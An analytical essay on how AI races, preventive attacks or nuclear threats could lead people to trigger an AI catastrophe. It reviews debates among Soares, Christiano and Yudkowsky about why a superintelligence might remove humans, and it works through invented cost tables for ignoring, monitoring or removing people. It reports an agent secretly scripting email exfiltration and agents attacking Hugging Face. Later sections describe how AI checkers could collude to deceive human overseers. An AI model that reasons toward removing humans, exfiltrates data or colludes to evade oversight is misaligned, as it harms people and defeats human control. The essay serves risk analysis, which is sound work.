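# How an AI race or a nuclear crisis could lead humans to trigger an AI catastrophe

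## How humans could set off an AI catastrophe

Most writing on the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence is about what an AI might do to people. A smaller literature examines how people could bring on a disaster through haste, provocation or attack, when patience would have avoided or at least delayed it. In this literature, an AI catastrophe is a global disaster caused by AI systems. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, call a risk catastrophic when it affects roughly a tenth of the world's population and humanity could still recover. They use "existential" for harm without recovery, such as extinction or permanent loss of power over the future. Writers on human triggers are mostly concerned with existential harm.

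### Basic terms

*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans. An example would be a single system that could do the desk work of a good accountant, programmer and lawyer. Definitions vary, however. OpenAI defines AGI as AI that can outperform humans across most economically valuable work, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, requires only the level of the median human, while *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) compares AGI with the most competent humans. So two people can agree on everything a model can do and still disagree about whether AGI has arrived.

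*Superintelligence* is AI far more capable than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. AlphaGo, which beat the best human Go players, is not a superintelligence because it is superhuman at only one game. Genewein and colleagues compare superintelligence to tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. A superintelligence would reliably outperform that group, perhaps while working ten times faster. A system well short of this standard could already be dangerous.

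Nobody has built a superintelligence, which Rendall and colleagues describe as "only a theoretical possibility" for now. The newest models of November 2026 include Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which the commentator Zvi discusses in *AI #195*. Genewein and colleagues judge current models superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough to be AGI. Axios reported that OpenAI announced in September that an unreleased model had produced a proof for one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. Yet models still make basic errors in projects with many steps, as Outlook India's *Beyond Human Intelligence* noted in November. AI also does a growing part of AI research. According to Inc. Russia, the UK's AI Security Institute wrote to the prime minister on 30 November that Claude did most of the work in 26% of Anthropic's research tasks in August, up from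 under 1% in February, though always with human supervision. Much of this evidence comes from the developers. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from data inside OpenAI and Google that AI manages much shorter tasks in real work than the benchmarks suggest. Zvi thinks superintelligent AI researchers could arrive within a year if trends continue, but adds that they might not.

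A *misaligned* AI pursues goals its makers did not intend. Developers train systems with rewards that stand in for what they want, and a capable system may find a way to earn the reward without doing what they want. Developers can see what a system does in training but not why, and many goals can produce the same good behaviour until conditions change. In a small example that OpenAI disclosed on 18 November 2026, one of its agents had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. According to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, the agent never ran them, and OpenAI suspected, but was not sure, that the behaviour came from training meant to make models resist malicious instructions.

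*Loss of control* is a state in which humans can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, has outlined one version, summarised by Axios, in which agents earn money, buy their own computing power and spread across networks. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that there must be no clear path to regaining control. Under that definition, a temporary escape does not count, but the computer scientist Stuart Russell already applies the term to the attack by OpenAI agents on the company Hugging Face in July 2026.

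People can also lose control of AI without any AI escaping. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) distinguishes active loss of control, in which AI systems circumvent or oppose human oversight, from passive loss of control, in which people delegate important decisions to AI because their competitors do or because they trust it. A bank whose rivals all trade by AI might do the same and later find that it has no staff left who could take over.

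A *decisive strategic advantage* is a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. If a state's AI could find and destroy an enemy's missile submarines and shoot down whatever the enemy still managed to launch, the enemy's nuclear deterrent would be worthless. Whether even a superintelligence could do this is disputed. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, thinks countermeasures would prevent it. But a government that merely fears a rival will gain such a lead already has a motive to race or to strike. A superintelligence that had escaped human control could also hold the advantage, rather than a state.

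A *trigger* is a human act that causes an AI catastrophe that might not otherwise have happened, or makes one happen sooner. For example, an order to skip a month of safety tests would be a trigger if the tests would have exposed a fault that later let an AI system escape.

### Takeover, misuse and triggered disaster

People often run together three kinds of disaster that call for different remedies. Imagine the same laboratory and the same powerful system in each.

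In an unprovoked takeover, the AI acts against humans no matter what they do. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Nate Soares argues that an AI entirely indifferent to people could use the energy in the biosphere and the sun, and would have no reason to leave either alone. Humans could not change this by behaving well once the system is running, so the only remedies are to give it better goals or not to build it.

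In misuse, by contrast, the AI obeys a harmful order, such as a government's instruction to design a pathogen. Grey and Segerie write that the system may work exactly as its designers meant it to, and that human intent creates the risk. Better alignment, in the narrow sense of doing what the user asks, would not help.

In a triggered disaster, a human action sets off or hastens a loss of control over AI that nobody wanted. For example, a government afraid of a foreign rival might order a laboratory to cut its testing short, and a system with a flaw that testing would have caught might escape human control. Or a human threat might give a system a reason to stop cooperating when it would otherwise have cooperated for years. The arguments about AI races and nuclear threats concern disasters of this kind.

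Most scenarios in which humans trigger an AI catastrophe also require a misaligned AI, since a hurried release of a system that happened to share its makers' aims would do far less damage. Grey and Segerie accordingly classify race dynamics as an "amplifier" that makes every kind of risk more likely and more severe, rather than as a main cause. Human conduct still deserves separate study, because people may be able to change it before they learn how to align a superintelligence.

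Some cases will be hard to classify. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* points out that people could cause a loss of control by deliberately releasing highly agentic AI, meaning AI that acts on its own for long periods. If the person who releases it wants people to die, the case is close to misuse, except that nobody controls the AI afterward. If the person is careless or believes the release will do good, it is a triggered disaster.

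### Four human moves

Most of the argument about triggers concerns four moves. They differ in whether a superintelligence already exists when humans make them.

**Racing** could lead to catastrophe without anyone attacking anyone else. Each developer or state hurries because it gains by being first. Rendall and colleagues expect a race to leave less time for alignment work, draw money and researchers away from safety, increase secrecy, and tempt programmers to loosen restraints on their systems. A race can also end in the passive loss of control, with each competitor handing over decisions to AI because the others have.

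**Building a second superintelligence** would be possible for humans who had just built the first, Soares reasons. People alone might not be able to threaten the first system, but a second superintelligence could, so the first has a motive to act against people before they finish building it. It has this motive even if nobody has started work, because people are capable of doing so. Paul Christiano, replying to the same essay, put more weight on the danger that powerful AI systems fight each other and humans die because the combatants need resources or speed.

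**Attacking a rival's AI programme**, with a cyberattack or a strike on data centres for example, would usually happen before a superintelligence exists. This is a *preventive attack*, meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. Rendall and colleagues see several reasons to doubt that it would happen. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, an attack might fail to stop the programme, and political leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. The researchers think an attack would be much more likely if one side could see that the other's AI was improving itself at runaway speed, so the temptation would be greatest just before a superintelligence appears. Even if an attack led to a catastrophic war between nuclear powers, it would count as a trigger for an AI catastrophe only if it also led to a loss of control. That could happen if the side that was attacked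 moved its remaining computers underground and dropped its safety checks to make up time.

Humans might **threaten an AI with nuclear weapons** once they believe a superintelligence is close. They fear that the AI will gain the upper hand, and the AI anticipates that they may try to shut it down. Rendall and colleagues observe that each side might then have an incentive to strike first, even if both would rather cooperate. They hold that the only chance to stop such a system would come before it reached superintelligence, so a later threat could fail to deter the AI and still provoke it.

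Of the four ways humans could set off a catastrophe, only racing and attacking a rival are possible in 2026, but they affect the other two. For example, a close race may end with two competitors each building a superintelligence.

### Testing whether an act was a trigger

An act counts as a trigger if, with everything before it unchanged, the catastrophe would have happened later or not at all without it. It does not count if the catastrophe would have happened at the same time anyway. Lawyers use a similar test when they ask whether an injury would have happened "but for" the defendant's negligence.

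We can't rerun history to see what would have happened without a particular move, and before the event we can only compare probabilities. Suppose F(t) is the chance that catastrophe has struck by year t if people make the move, and G(t) is the chance if they don't. If F stays above G permanently, the move adds catastrophes that would never have happened, but if G eventually catches up, the move only brings forward catastrophes that would have happened anyway.

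Whether humans trigger an AI catastrophe depends on which alternative we compare it with. No AI catastrophe could happen in a world that never built AI, so under that comparison humans trigger every one, and the word "trigger" does not distinguish between cases. The useful comparison is with a world where AI is still developed but humans do not take some further action.

Whether haste counts as a trigger also depends on whose haste one imagines removing. If one of five racing laboratories drops out and the other four still finish on the same date, that laboratory's haste was not a trigger, although the haste of all five together was. Much of the public dispute about slowing down depends on this choice. When the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in September 2026 that America cannot pause "because the Chinese won't pause", as Axios reported, he was comparing the race with a world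 in which only one side stops. In *People must remain in control of the future*, written after OpenAI had paused some of its own work and weakened its competitive position, the company calls for shared standards among developers. It is comparing the race with a world in which everyone holds back, and racing looks much worse in that comparison than in Bessent's.

One hard case is a race that makes an otherwise inevitable disaster happen two years earlier, in 2038 instead of 2040. In 2039, F is 1 and G is 0; from 2040, both are 1. The race is a trigger under the definition because it made the catastrophe happen sooner. One could object that this stretches the word, since misaligned AI would have killed everyone anyway, but the earlier date matters. If the disaster is extinction, losing two years for some eight billion people means losing about sixteen billion years of life. It would be wrong,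 though, to blame the race for the loss of humanity's whole future, which on these assumptions would have been lost without it.

The example's weak point is its assumption that the catastrophe would have happened anyway. Two more years would allow more work on alignment, and nobody can be certain that the work would fail. If it had even a one-in-ten chance of success, G would level off at 0.9 instead of reaching 1. In one case out of ten, the race would then have caused a catastrophe that would otherwise not have happened, and in the other nine it would have brought the catastrophe forward by two years. For anyone who cares about the long-term future, losing that small chance of avoiding the catastrophe matters more than losing the two years.

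Racing might instead raise the risk in the early years but lower it overall, so that F starts above G and ends below it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who in 2024 urged the United States to compete fiercely, argued that a country with a healthy lead could use some of that time to get safety right. This argument depends on the leading country using its lead that way, and Rendall and colleagues find that the Trump administration has shown little concern for whether a superintelligence would be properly aligned.

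## Why a superintelligence might fear the next one humans build

Humans who had just lost control of a superintelligence would have few ways left to threaten it. They might still have nuclear weapons, and they would still know how to build a superintelligence. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, rests his argument about a second superintelligence on that knowledge. It takes up only a short paragraph and a footnote of *But why would the AI kill us?*, and comes down to four premises:

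1. Humans who have built one superintelligence can build another.
2. The second superintelligence could threaten the first, even if humans on their own could not.
3. Removing humans is easier for the first system than policing them, and easier than hardening everything it builds against a rival.
4. The first system does not care whether humans live.

If all four are true, a system that aims to keep what it has will remove humans early, and it needs no emotion to do so. Soares and his co-author Eliezer Yudkowsky say a machine "wants" something in the way a chess engine wants to win, as Kraus (2025) explains in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a critical review of their book. "Fear" can be read the same way, to mean that the system reliably acts to make a rival less likely.

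Soares offers this as an extra reason for an AI to kill humans. He thinks an indifferent AI would kill them for resources anyway, and calls the outcome "overdetermined". In another footnote he suggests that the AI would take people apart even before it could make anything more useful from their atoms, so that they could not create other AIs. If he is right about resources, the threat of a rival would mainly make the deaths happen sooner. But if the AI would otherwise have left people alone, the threat could lead it to kill them.

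Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes the case to a wider public, and accounts of it focus on resources. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) compares humans to orangutans, whose forests people clear without malice, and does not mention a rival superintelligence. Soares also gave resources as the reason on the podcast Clearer Thinking shortly before publication. *Resources for Chapter 5*, a page of replies to objections on the book's website, names two central points: humans are not the most efficient solution to almost any problem, and an AI is unlikely to care about them even slightly. The argument about rivals also assumes the second point, and most of the dispute is about that assumption.

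### Whether a second system would be dangerous

Just after the first superintelligence appears, humans could almost certainly build another, because the engineers would still be alive and the data centres would still be running. One commenter on Soares's post reasoned that a second success is highly probable after a first.

That ability depends on equipment, however, so an AI could take the equipment and leave the people alive. Another commenter thought a superintelligence could very easily seize all the graphics processors, the chips developers use to train AI. A third suggested that it could wreck all human technology, since eight billion people living like cavemen would not produce a rival any time soon. The same commenter pointed out that this might still kill most people, because they depend on a global supply chain to stay alive. Seizing only the chips would do much less harm.

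One participant in the discussion argued that a superintelligence should worry less about a human-built rival than about whether its own successors will share its goals, because it would be far better than humans at building superintelligences. Humans without powerful AI allies would not be competitive. Someone replied that an AI can have both problems at once. The first participant answered that a human-built rival would matter only if intelligence had a ceiling somewhat above the human level. The first system would then quickly surpass humans and stall, and a latecomer could catch up. Without a ceiling, the first system would keep improving while humans tried to repeat their success with whatever equipment they had left.

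I find this objection strong but incomplete, because a rival could do damage without winning. A weaker system could sabotage factories for a month, or force the first superintelligence to devote part of its industry to defense. Soares claims only that the next superintelligence "could in principle be a problem", and an AI with a great deal to lose might act to prevent even a small risk.

Removing humans would also leave some rivals in place. Kraus notes that billions of highly competent AI agents might already be running by the time a full superintelligence emerges, and could get in its way. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that humans would not know how to keep those agents on their side, and that the agents could collude and exclude humans. But a superintelligence that can make a deal with billions of existing agents, or defeat them, has less reason to worry about one more AI that humans might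 build later.

### What it would cost to leave humans alive

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied to Soares in the comments by asking for quantities. He guessed that killing humans would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth more resources. The energy in the biosphere matters little. Sparing people would mainly slow the AI down, because expanding its industry as fast as possible would wreck the human habitat. Christiano guessed that keeping the Earth livable would delay the AI by closer to a month than a year, which is almost nothing to a system with billions of years ahead of it.

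He estimated that security would take just as few resources. He wrote that even a moderately advanced civilisation could use much less than a trillionth of its resources and face much less than a one-in-a-billion chance of being seriously inconvenienced by humanity. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people collectively spend far more than that on preserving the environment, or on respecting gods they are fairly sure do not exist.

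Sparing humans would take so few resources that a superintelligence with even a very faint concern for them would do it. But a faint preference for having them gone would be enough for it to get rid of them, as Christiano acknowledged. He put the chance that an AI takeover kills billions of people at about 50%.

Another commenter argued that assigning several superintelligent police officers to every living person would take little energy compared with what people's own bodies use, and even less compared with a trillionth of the AI's resources. The officers could also run the humans' habitat and its machinery.

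A rough calculation supports this. A human body uses about 100 watts, so eight billion people use some 800 billion watts. If an AI used the same amount of power to police them, it would need about two parts in a quadrillion of the sun's output. This assumes that the AI runs about as efficiently as a human brain, and today's chips are much less efficient. But even a thousand times as much power would be only two trillionths of the sun's output. An AI still drawing on the human power grid, however, would need nearly a quarter of all the electricity the world now generates, even if it were as efficient as a brain.

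Soares did not reply directly to the comment about police, but his footnote had anticipated the idea. He asked there, "Why leave clever antagonists at your rear?" The monitoring would have to catch and stop people who were actively trying to subvert it, and he thought disassembling them sounded much easier.

He told Christiano that he had not thought much about the question, and that his post concerned only an AI that is completely indifferent to people. Whether an AI would be indifferent was a separate matter. Christiano's figures do not refute this narrower claim, because an AI that gives human lives no weight would have reason enough to end them for a saving of one trillionth. The two disagree about whether an AI would give human lives any weight.

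Soares thought it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something rather like humans. He expected it to satisfy that concern by building an improved facsimile of humanity, which he counts as killing us. On the book's website, *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* similarly answers "Not in the way that matters", and warns that an AI which behaves nicely 95% of the time need not be 95% nice. It may have many reasons to behave nicely, most of which would not lead it to set anything aside for people.

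*Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, an essay that describes itself as low-effort and very speculative, is more hopeful. It gives roughly an 85% chance that an AI that had seized power would have at least a small motive to keep humans alive. The motive could be kindness, or the AI might expect to meet aliens who would reward it for having spared its makers.

One reader of the essay objected that a billionth of the reachable universe might still be a galaxy of a hundred billion stars. Someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at five cents spends the whole fruit budget on peaches, rather than 1% of it on apples. In the same way, an AI that mildly preferred a living humanity to a dead one might still prefer the galaxy. The reply was that caring slightly, in the sense that matters here, means being willing to give up that small share when the decision comes up, and that even fairly utilitarian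 people probably would not kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy.

I think the reader is right that a mild preference for something does not guarantee a willingness to give something up for it, and the reply mostly settles what "slight" should mean. It cannot establish that AIs will have this kind of concern. The 85% is one person's judgement, and nobody can check it against an actual superintelligence.

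### Ignore, monitor or remove

This example uses invented numbers to show how these considerations combine. Suppose a mature superintelligence controls the solar system and must decide whether to ignore, monitor, or remove humans. If humans built a rival, it would lose a tenth of everything it expects to have in the future. Let *w* be the share of that total it would give up to keep humans alive.

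For each option, the AI multiplies the chance of a rival by the loss a rival would cause, then adds the direct loss from the option. If humans die, it also adds *w*. All amounts below are in billionths of the AI's future resources.

| Option | Direct cost | Chance of a rival | Expected loss to a rival | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore humans | 1 | 1 in a million | 100 | 101 |
| Monitor them | 2 | 1 in a billion | 0.1 | 2.1 |
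| Remove them | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 + *w* |

To ignore humans, a superintelligence would directly give up the resources needed to keep the Earth livable. Monitoring and policing them would take another billionth of its resources, which is a generous allowance by the commenter's standards.

An AI with no concern for humans has a *w* of zero, so it removes them, even though this gains it only two billionths of its future compared with monitoring them. If *w* is above two billionths, it monitors them instead. Soares is therefore right that an indifferent AI would remove humans, and Christiano is right that very little concern would reverse that decision.

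In general, monitoring beats removal when

*w* > (cost of monitoring − cost of removal) + (chance of a rival despite monitoring × loss from a rival).

This formula does not include the chance that humans would build a rival if the AI ignored them. Even if people left alone were ten times as likely to build one, that would not make removing them more attractive than monitoring them. Soares therefore needs to show that humanity would stay dangerous even while a superintelligence was monitoring it.

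His remark about clever antagonists is meant to supply that. Suppose people under surveillance had a one-in-10,000 chance of building a rival, instead of one in a billion. The AI's expected loss under monitoring would rise to about one part in 100,000, and *w* would have to exceed that for the AI to spare them. An AI with only a faint concern for people would then remove them. But I find it hard to see how people could build a rival while several superintelligent guards watched each of them, especially after the AI had taken their chips.

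For a superintelligence that spares humans, ignoring them altogether would be the better approach only if the chance of humans building a rival fell below about one in 90 million. Confiscating their chips and chip factories might reduce the chance that far.

### Early and mature systems

An early system, meaning an AI that has escaped control but does not yet have secure power of its own, is in a quite different position. It could already be cleverer than any human, but it might be running on rented computers and relying on human workers to keep the electricity on. People could still find it and shut it down, and a rival from a competing laboratory might be only months behind.

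Christiano made a similar distinction. He considered the human threat to a very powerful AI negligible, but he thought a weak AI might kill a great many people on the way to power. It might threaten humans to make them back down, and then carry out the threats. Or killing people might be the only way it could ensure they were harmless.

*Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* likewise expects weaker AIs to kill a larger share of people, because they would find it harder to secure a very high chance of success without doing so. Excluding worlds where industrial expansion has already caused extinction, it guesses that the struggle for power would kill around a quarter of humanity on average, with a 5% chance of killing everyone. It adds that a tiny motive to keep humans alive could protect them from a mature AI's industry, but probably not from the struggle for power.

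The same calculation shows why a superintelligence might fear the next one humans build. If a rival would make an early system lose half its future, the amounts in the calculation are hundredths instead of billionths.

| Option | Direct cost | Chance of a rival | Expected loss to a rival | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore humans | 0 | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Monitor them | 1% | 4% | 2% | 3% |
| Remove them | 2% | 0 | 0 | 2% + *w* |

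This AI would choose monitoring only if it were willing to give up more than 1% of its future for human survival. That threshold is five million times the one in the mature system.

The table assumes that an early system can remove humans while losing only 2% of its future. One commenter complained that the whole discussion took such power for granted, and thought the first AI to try to eradicate humanity might well fail. An early system could also need people, such as electricians and chip makers. If killing them raised the loss from 2% to 4%, monitoring humans would be the better option even for an AI that cared nothing for them.

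Soares's argument therefore works best in a middle period, when an AI is strong enough to kill everyone but not yet strong enough to be safe from whatever they might build. The commenter who proposed seizing the chips thought there was only a very narrow range of cases in which an AI would kill humans solely because it feared a rival. I agree that the range is narrow for a system that soon controls all the computing power, but I doubt that it is empty, because killing people may take less ability than governing them. In Kraus's retelling of the three-chapter story in Yudkowsky and Soares's book, an AI called Sable starts a pandemic before it improves itself into a true superintelligence.

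Kraus finds it unrealistic that, in the story, Sable's makers do no real safety testing and nobody ever suspects an AI of causing a plague that lasts for years. More alert people would be more likely to stop an early system, and it would have more to fear from them.

How long the middle period lasts depends on how fast AI improves. Soares told Christiano that he did not expect drawn-out fights over resources, and suspected that they disagreed about how hard it is for a single AI to gain a decisive strategic advantage. If AI improves quickly, humans will have little time in which they could frighten it. Kraus doubts that AIs will go abruptly from being safe to study to being able to kill everyone. If he is right, the dangerous period could last for years, but people could use that time to study and monitor stronger AIs with weaker ones.

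### If humans could prove they had stopped

Promising not to build another superintelligence would do little to protect humans, because the existing one would worry about what people are able to do, and governments change their minds. It would want evidence that nobody had the chips, the factories or a hidden data centre, and that this would still be true in fifty years.

Yudkowsky and Soares propose an international treaty to prevent the first superintelligence by monitoring most high-performance AI chips and shutting down research that could lead to one. If the treaty failed and a superintelligence were built, the AI could in principle use the same inspections to check that humans were not working on a second. Monitoring most chips might not be enough, though, because humans could use the rest to build another.

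Soares's case against policing would also be weaker if people cooperated. He expected monitoring to be hard because humans would try to subvert it. If they opened their data centres to inspection, monitoring would take fewer resources and miss less.

For the early system in the example, a credible renunciation could determine whether it removes humans. If renunciation cut the chance of a rival from 20% to 2%, the AI would lose only 1% of its future by ignoring humans, compared with 2% by removing them. Even an indifferent AI would then leave them alone, at least on this account. Renunciation changes much less for the mature system. Even with no rival to worry about, it would lose one billionth of its future by ignoring humans and a tenth of that by removing them, so an AI that cared nothing for people would still remove them. Its reason would be the one in Soares's argument about resources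 rather than his argument about rivals.

But the early system may become the mature one. People who gave up their chips to reassure it would then have nothing to bargain with, and it could break the deal and lose almost nothing. The philosopher Will MacAskill, who has discussed coexistence with superintelligence on Rob Wiblin's podcast, wants institutions that let humans and AIs make credible contracts with each other. He would also pay AI systems for their work and train them to be very risk-averse.

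A risk-averse AI would dislike the gamble of attacking humanity, but it would also dislike living alongside people who might build its rival, which could give it a reason to attack. A verified end to work on rival AIs would remove that reason and leave the AI's dislike of the gamble. Combining this with risk aversion would therefore probably reduce the danger more than either would alone. A contract with the AI would still have to bind it after it stopped needing anything from people, and nobody has yet shown how to write one that would.

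## Conflict between rival superintelligences

A close race could end with two or more developers reaching superintelligence within weeks of each other. Killing people to prevent a rival superintelligence would then make no sense for either AI, because the rival would already exist. Each system would face a far greater threat from the other than from anything humans could still build. Paul Christiano fears that such systems would fight and that people would die as a by-product. Eliezer Yudkowsky expects them to reach an agreement that excludes people. Others, including Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early writing on nanotechnology, think people could use such systems to check one another.

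### One dominant AI or several

In a one-AI world, a single system has a decisive strategic advantage over everyone else, human or machine. Writers often call such a system a *singleton*. In a many-AI world, which they call *multipolar*, several systems with different goals coexist and none can overpower the rest. Soares writes of "the AI" throughout *But why would the AI kill us?*, and one commenter objected that this takes a singleton for granted.

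Rival AIs are hard to count because developers run many copies of each trained model. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo asked her to imagine one to five companies, each running a million copies of its one to three smartest AIs. That would amount to about ten distinct minds. If all the copies of a model pursue the same goal, a million of them count as one AI when assessing the risk of conflict between rivals.

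Which world a race produces depends partly on how far ahead the leader is, and a given lead matters more the faster AI improves. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that if current trends continue until AI systems contribute as much research as all human researchers, AI research effort would then keep growing at least 25-fold a year, with a tenfold gain from efficiency and a 2.5-fold gain from more computing power. This estimate is for all the world's AI together. If it also held for each of two developers on the same path, a one-month lead would give the leader 1.3 times its rival's research effort, a three-month lead 2.2 times, and a one-year lead 25 times.

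An AI with a lead in research would still need time to turn it into a lead in weapons or factories. A sceptic in the discussion of Soares's essay listed what an AI would still need, including energy, materials, robots and legal permission, and thought it nearly impossible to get around all of these requirements within days. Growth may also stall. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts that the largest training runs will reach limits on electricity and other inputs after growing roughly another 10,000-fold. Rivals could catch up while the leader was stuck at such a limit.

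Another participant, who had worked with a published model of AI progress, expected AI to advance from AGI to superintelligence in less than six months. This participant found a world with several competing groups plausible, but put its probability at no more than 80%.

Theft could suddenly wipe out a lead. Kokotajlo said that security experts at the major laboratories had told him the Chinese Communist Party had probably penetrated them already and could take whatever it really wanted. This is second-hand, and he did not name the experts. A thief who takes only the methods must still train a system, which may turn out to have quite different goals, whereas a stolen model keeps the goals it already has, including any faults in them. Two hostile governments could then each be running a copy of the same misaligned AI, and those copies might have less reason to fight each other than the governments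 think.

### Why a few days matter to an AI at war

Christiano guessed that keeping the Earth livable would delay an AI by about a month, so he thought a lone superintelligence would lose little by sparing people. He said this reasoning changes if powerful AIs are fighting each other. Expanding a few days sooner can give one AI a much larger share of resources, even though it barely increases the total that AIs eventually get. An AI at war might therefore seize resources that humans need, or build industry so fast that it ruins the climate. Christiano called this the most likely reason for humanity to die after an AI takeover.

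Some invented numbers illustrate the size of the effect. Suppose a lone AI has ten billion years ahead of it, so each month it saves is worth about eight trillionths of its future. Now suppose it faces an equal rival, and each side can double its factories, power stations and computers every thirty days. One of them gets a head start by no longer protecting the human habitat. If the two then divide everything in proportion to their size, or each has a chance of winning in that proportion, the AI with the head start can expect the shares in the fourth column. The last column is for wars in which size matters more, with odds proportional to the square of each side's size. Without a head start, each AI would expect 50%.

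| Head start | Gain to a lone AI | Size compared with its rival | Share if it follows size | Share if it follows size squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 0.5 trillionths | 1.05 times | 51.2% | 52.3% |
| 7 days | 2 trillionths | 1.18 times | 54% | 58% |
| 30 days | 8 trillionths | 2 times | 66.7% | 80% |

Even under the gentler rule, a two-day head start gains the AI more than one percentage point of everything there is to win, about twenty billion times what two days are worth to an AI with no rival. The conclusion wouldn't change much if the assumed doubling time were far too short. If industry took two years to double, a month's head start would still gain the AI 0.7 of a percentage point, nearly a billion times what a month is worth to an AI with no rival.

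A slight concern for humans could lead a lone AI to spare them, but it would do little to protect them from two rivals. Suppose both AIs would give up a billionth of their future to keep people alive. Each would accept a month's delay if the other did too, since they would still divide everything equally and would lose only trillionths. But if only one waits, it gets a third and its rival gets two thirds, and people die anyway because the rival destroys their habitat. Both therefore hurry, and they still end up with half each, but everyone on Earth dies. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both are better off if neither defects than if both do.

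The argument holds only if the AIs are fairly evenly matched and the war lasts long enough for industrial growth to decide it. Soares doubted the second condition because he expected one AI to gain a decisive advantage quickly. If the war ended within hours, neither side would have a reason to cover the continents with industry, though the weapons might still kill a great many people.

### Bargains that leave humans out

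War is wasteful, so the two AIs have a reason to avoid it. If they are equally strong and fighting would destroy a fifth of what they are fighting over, each can expect to get 40% of it by going to war and 50% by splitting it evenly. Yudkowsky thinks superintelligences would be very good at finding and keeping agreements that avoid war. In *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect disaster published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, he argues that if twenty superintelligences with different goals shared a world with humanity, the natural outcome would be for them to cooperate with each other and not with humans.

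His reason is that a superintelligence could examine another's code, or at least estimate what it probably is, and work out whether the other would keep a promise. Humans can't reason reliably about a superintelligence's code, so they could not tell a binding promise from a false one. They would also have little to offer that the AIs could not take.

Bayesian Investor's *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022), a blog post responding to Yudkowsky, describes the ideal version of such a deal. The AIs read each other's code, negotiate terms that give each as much control over the future as it could expect to win, and adopt a single shared goal that reflects those terms. Bayesian Investor doubts that it would go so smoothly, because an AI's values may not fit into an explicit formula and the AI may lie about which code it runs. An AI that suspects it has been shown fake code faces the prisoner's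 dilemma again.

A commenter on Soares's essay was more blunt and pessimistic, saying the AIs could divide the universe among themselves and forget to include humanity in the negotiations. Someone replied that AIs can trade with people too, especially if people have AI tools of their own. The same person saw no clear reason why AIs should find it easier to coordinate with one another than humans do, since the obstacles come from game theory and not from stupidity. That is a fair point, but if AIs could inspect one another's code, they could check whether the other side means what it says, which would remove one of those obstacles.

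Christiano's and Yudkowsky's arguments weaken each other. If superintelligences can make agreements that hold, they don't need to race each other to ruin the Earth. Any of them could then ask the others to leave the Earth alone, and the others would give up very little by agreeing. Suppose each of the twenty AIs had a one-in-ten chance of caring enough to ask. If those chances were independent, the probability that at least one would ask would be 88%. They probably would not be independent, because developers train their systems on similar data with similar methods, and some of the AIs might prefer humans gone. Still, bargaining among the AIs would be fatal to humans only if none of them asked for humans to be spared, which returns to the earlier dispute about whether an AI would care about humans at all.

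One participant in the discussion thought AIs could take over even while fighting each other. The European colonial powers fought each other constantly and still took over most of the world, and their rivalries made little difference to the peoples they conquered. There were exceptions, such as Siam, which lost territory to Britain and France but stayed independent, partly because both preferred a buffer between their empires. Humans may have nothing comparable to offer rival superintelligences.

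### Setting AIs to check one another

If people have several powerful AIs before any of them escapes control, they could try to use the differences between the systems to their advantage. Bayesian Investor compares this hope to the checks and balances of the US constitution. For example, one AI might design a new machine while AIs from other developers looked for hidden dangers in the design and earned a reward for each one they found. The AIs would not need to be trustworthy, as long as they could not collude to deceive people.

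Adding checkers makes such an agreement harder. If each of ten checkers has a one-in-five chance of reporting a dangerous design, and the chances are independent, at least one will report it 89% of the time. But if the ten are copies of one model that all reach the same decision, the chance stays at 20%. The scheme depends on the checkers being different from each other, and if Kokotajlo's guess of ten minds for the entire industry is right, there are few to choose from.

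Yudkowsky gives an example of how having one AI check another's work would fail even if the two were different systems. The AI that makes a design secretly wants to fill the universe with staples, and the AI that checks it secretly wants paperclips. Without knowing what the checker wants, the designer can commit to giving half the universe to any checker that approves the design, and a checker that can verify the commitment has good reason to accept. Or the designer could hide in its design the code for a new superintelligence that the checker can see will divide the universe between them. The two exchange no message that a human could intercept and understand.

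Yudkowsky says, though, that these schemes stop working only once AIs can reason about one another's code. Weaker systems might check each other quite well. The danger is that people would keep relying on the arrangement after it stopped working, because a checker that had joined the conspiracy would keep approving designs just as an honest one would.

Holden Karnofsky doubts that a balance of power among companies and governments would help either. In Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, he argues that if AIs have goals unlike ours and are willing to work together against us, the danger depends on how many of them there are and what resources they control. He estimates that whoever trained the first human-level AI could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for a year. He expects some warning signs but doubts that people could act on them in time.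 Civil wars and revolutions have warning signs too, he argues, yet people in them still go quickly from not fighting to fighting once they see a chance to act together.

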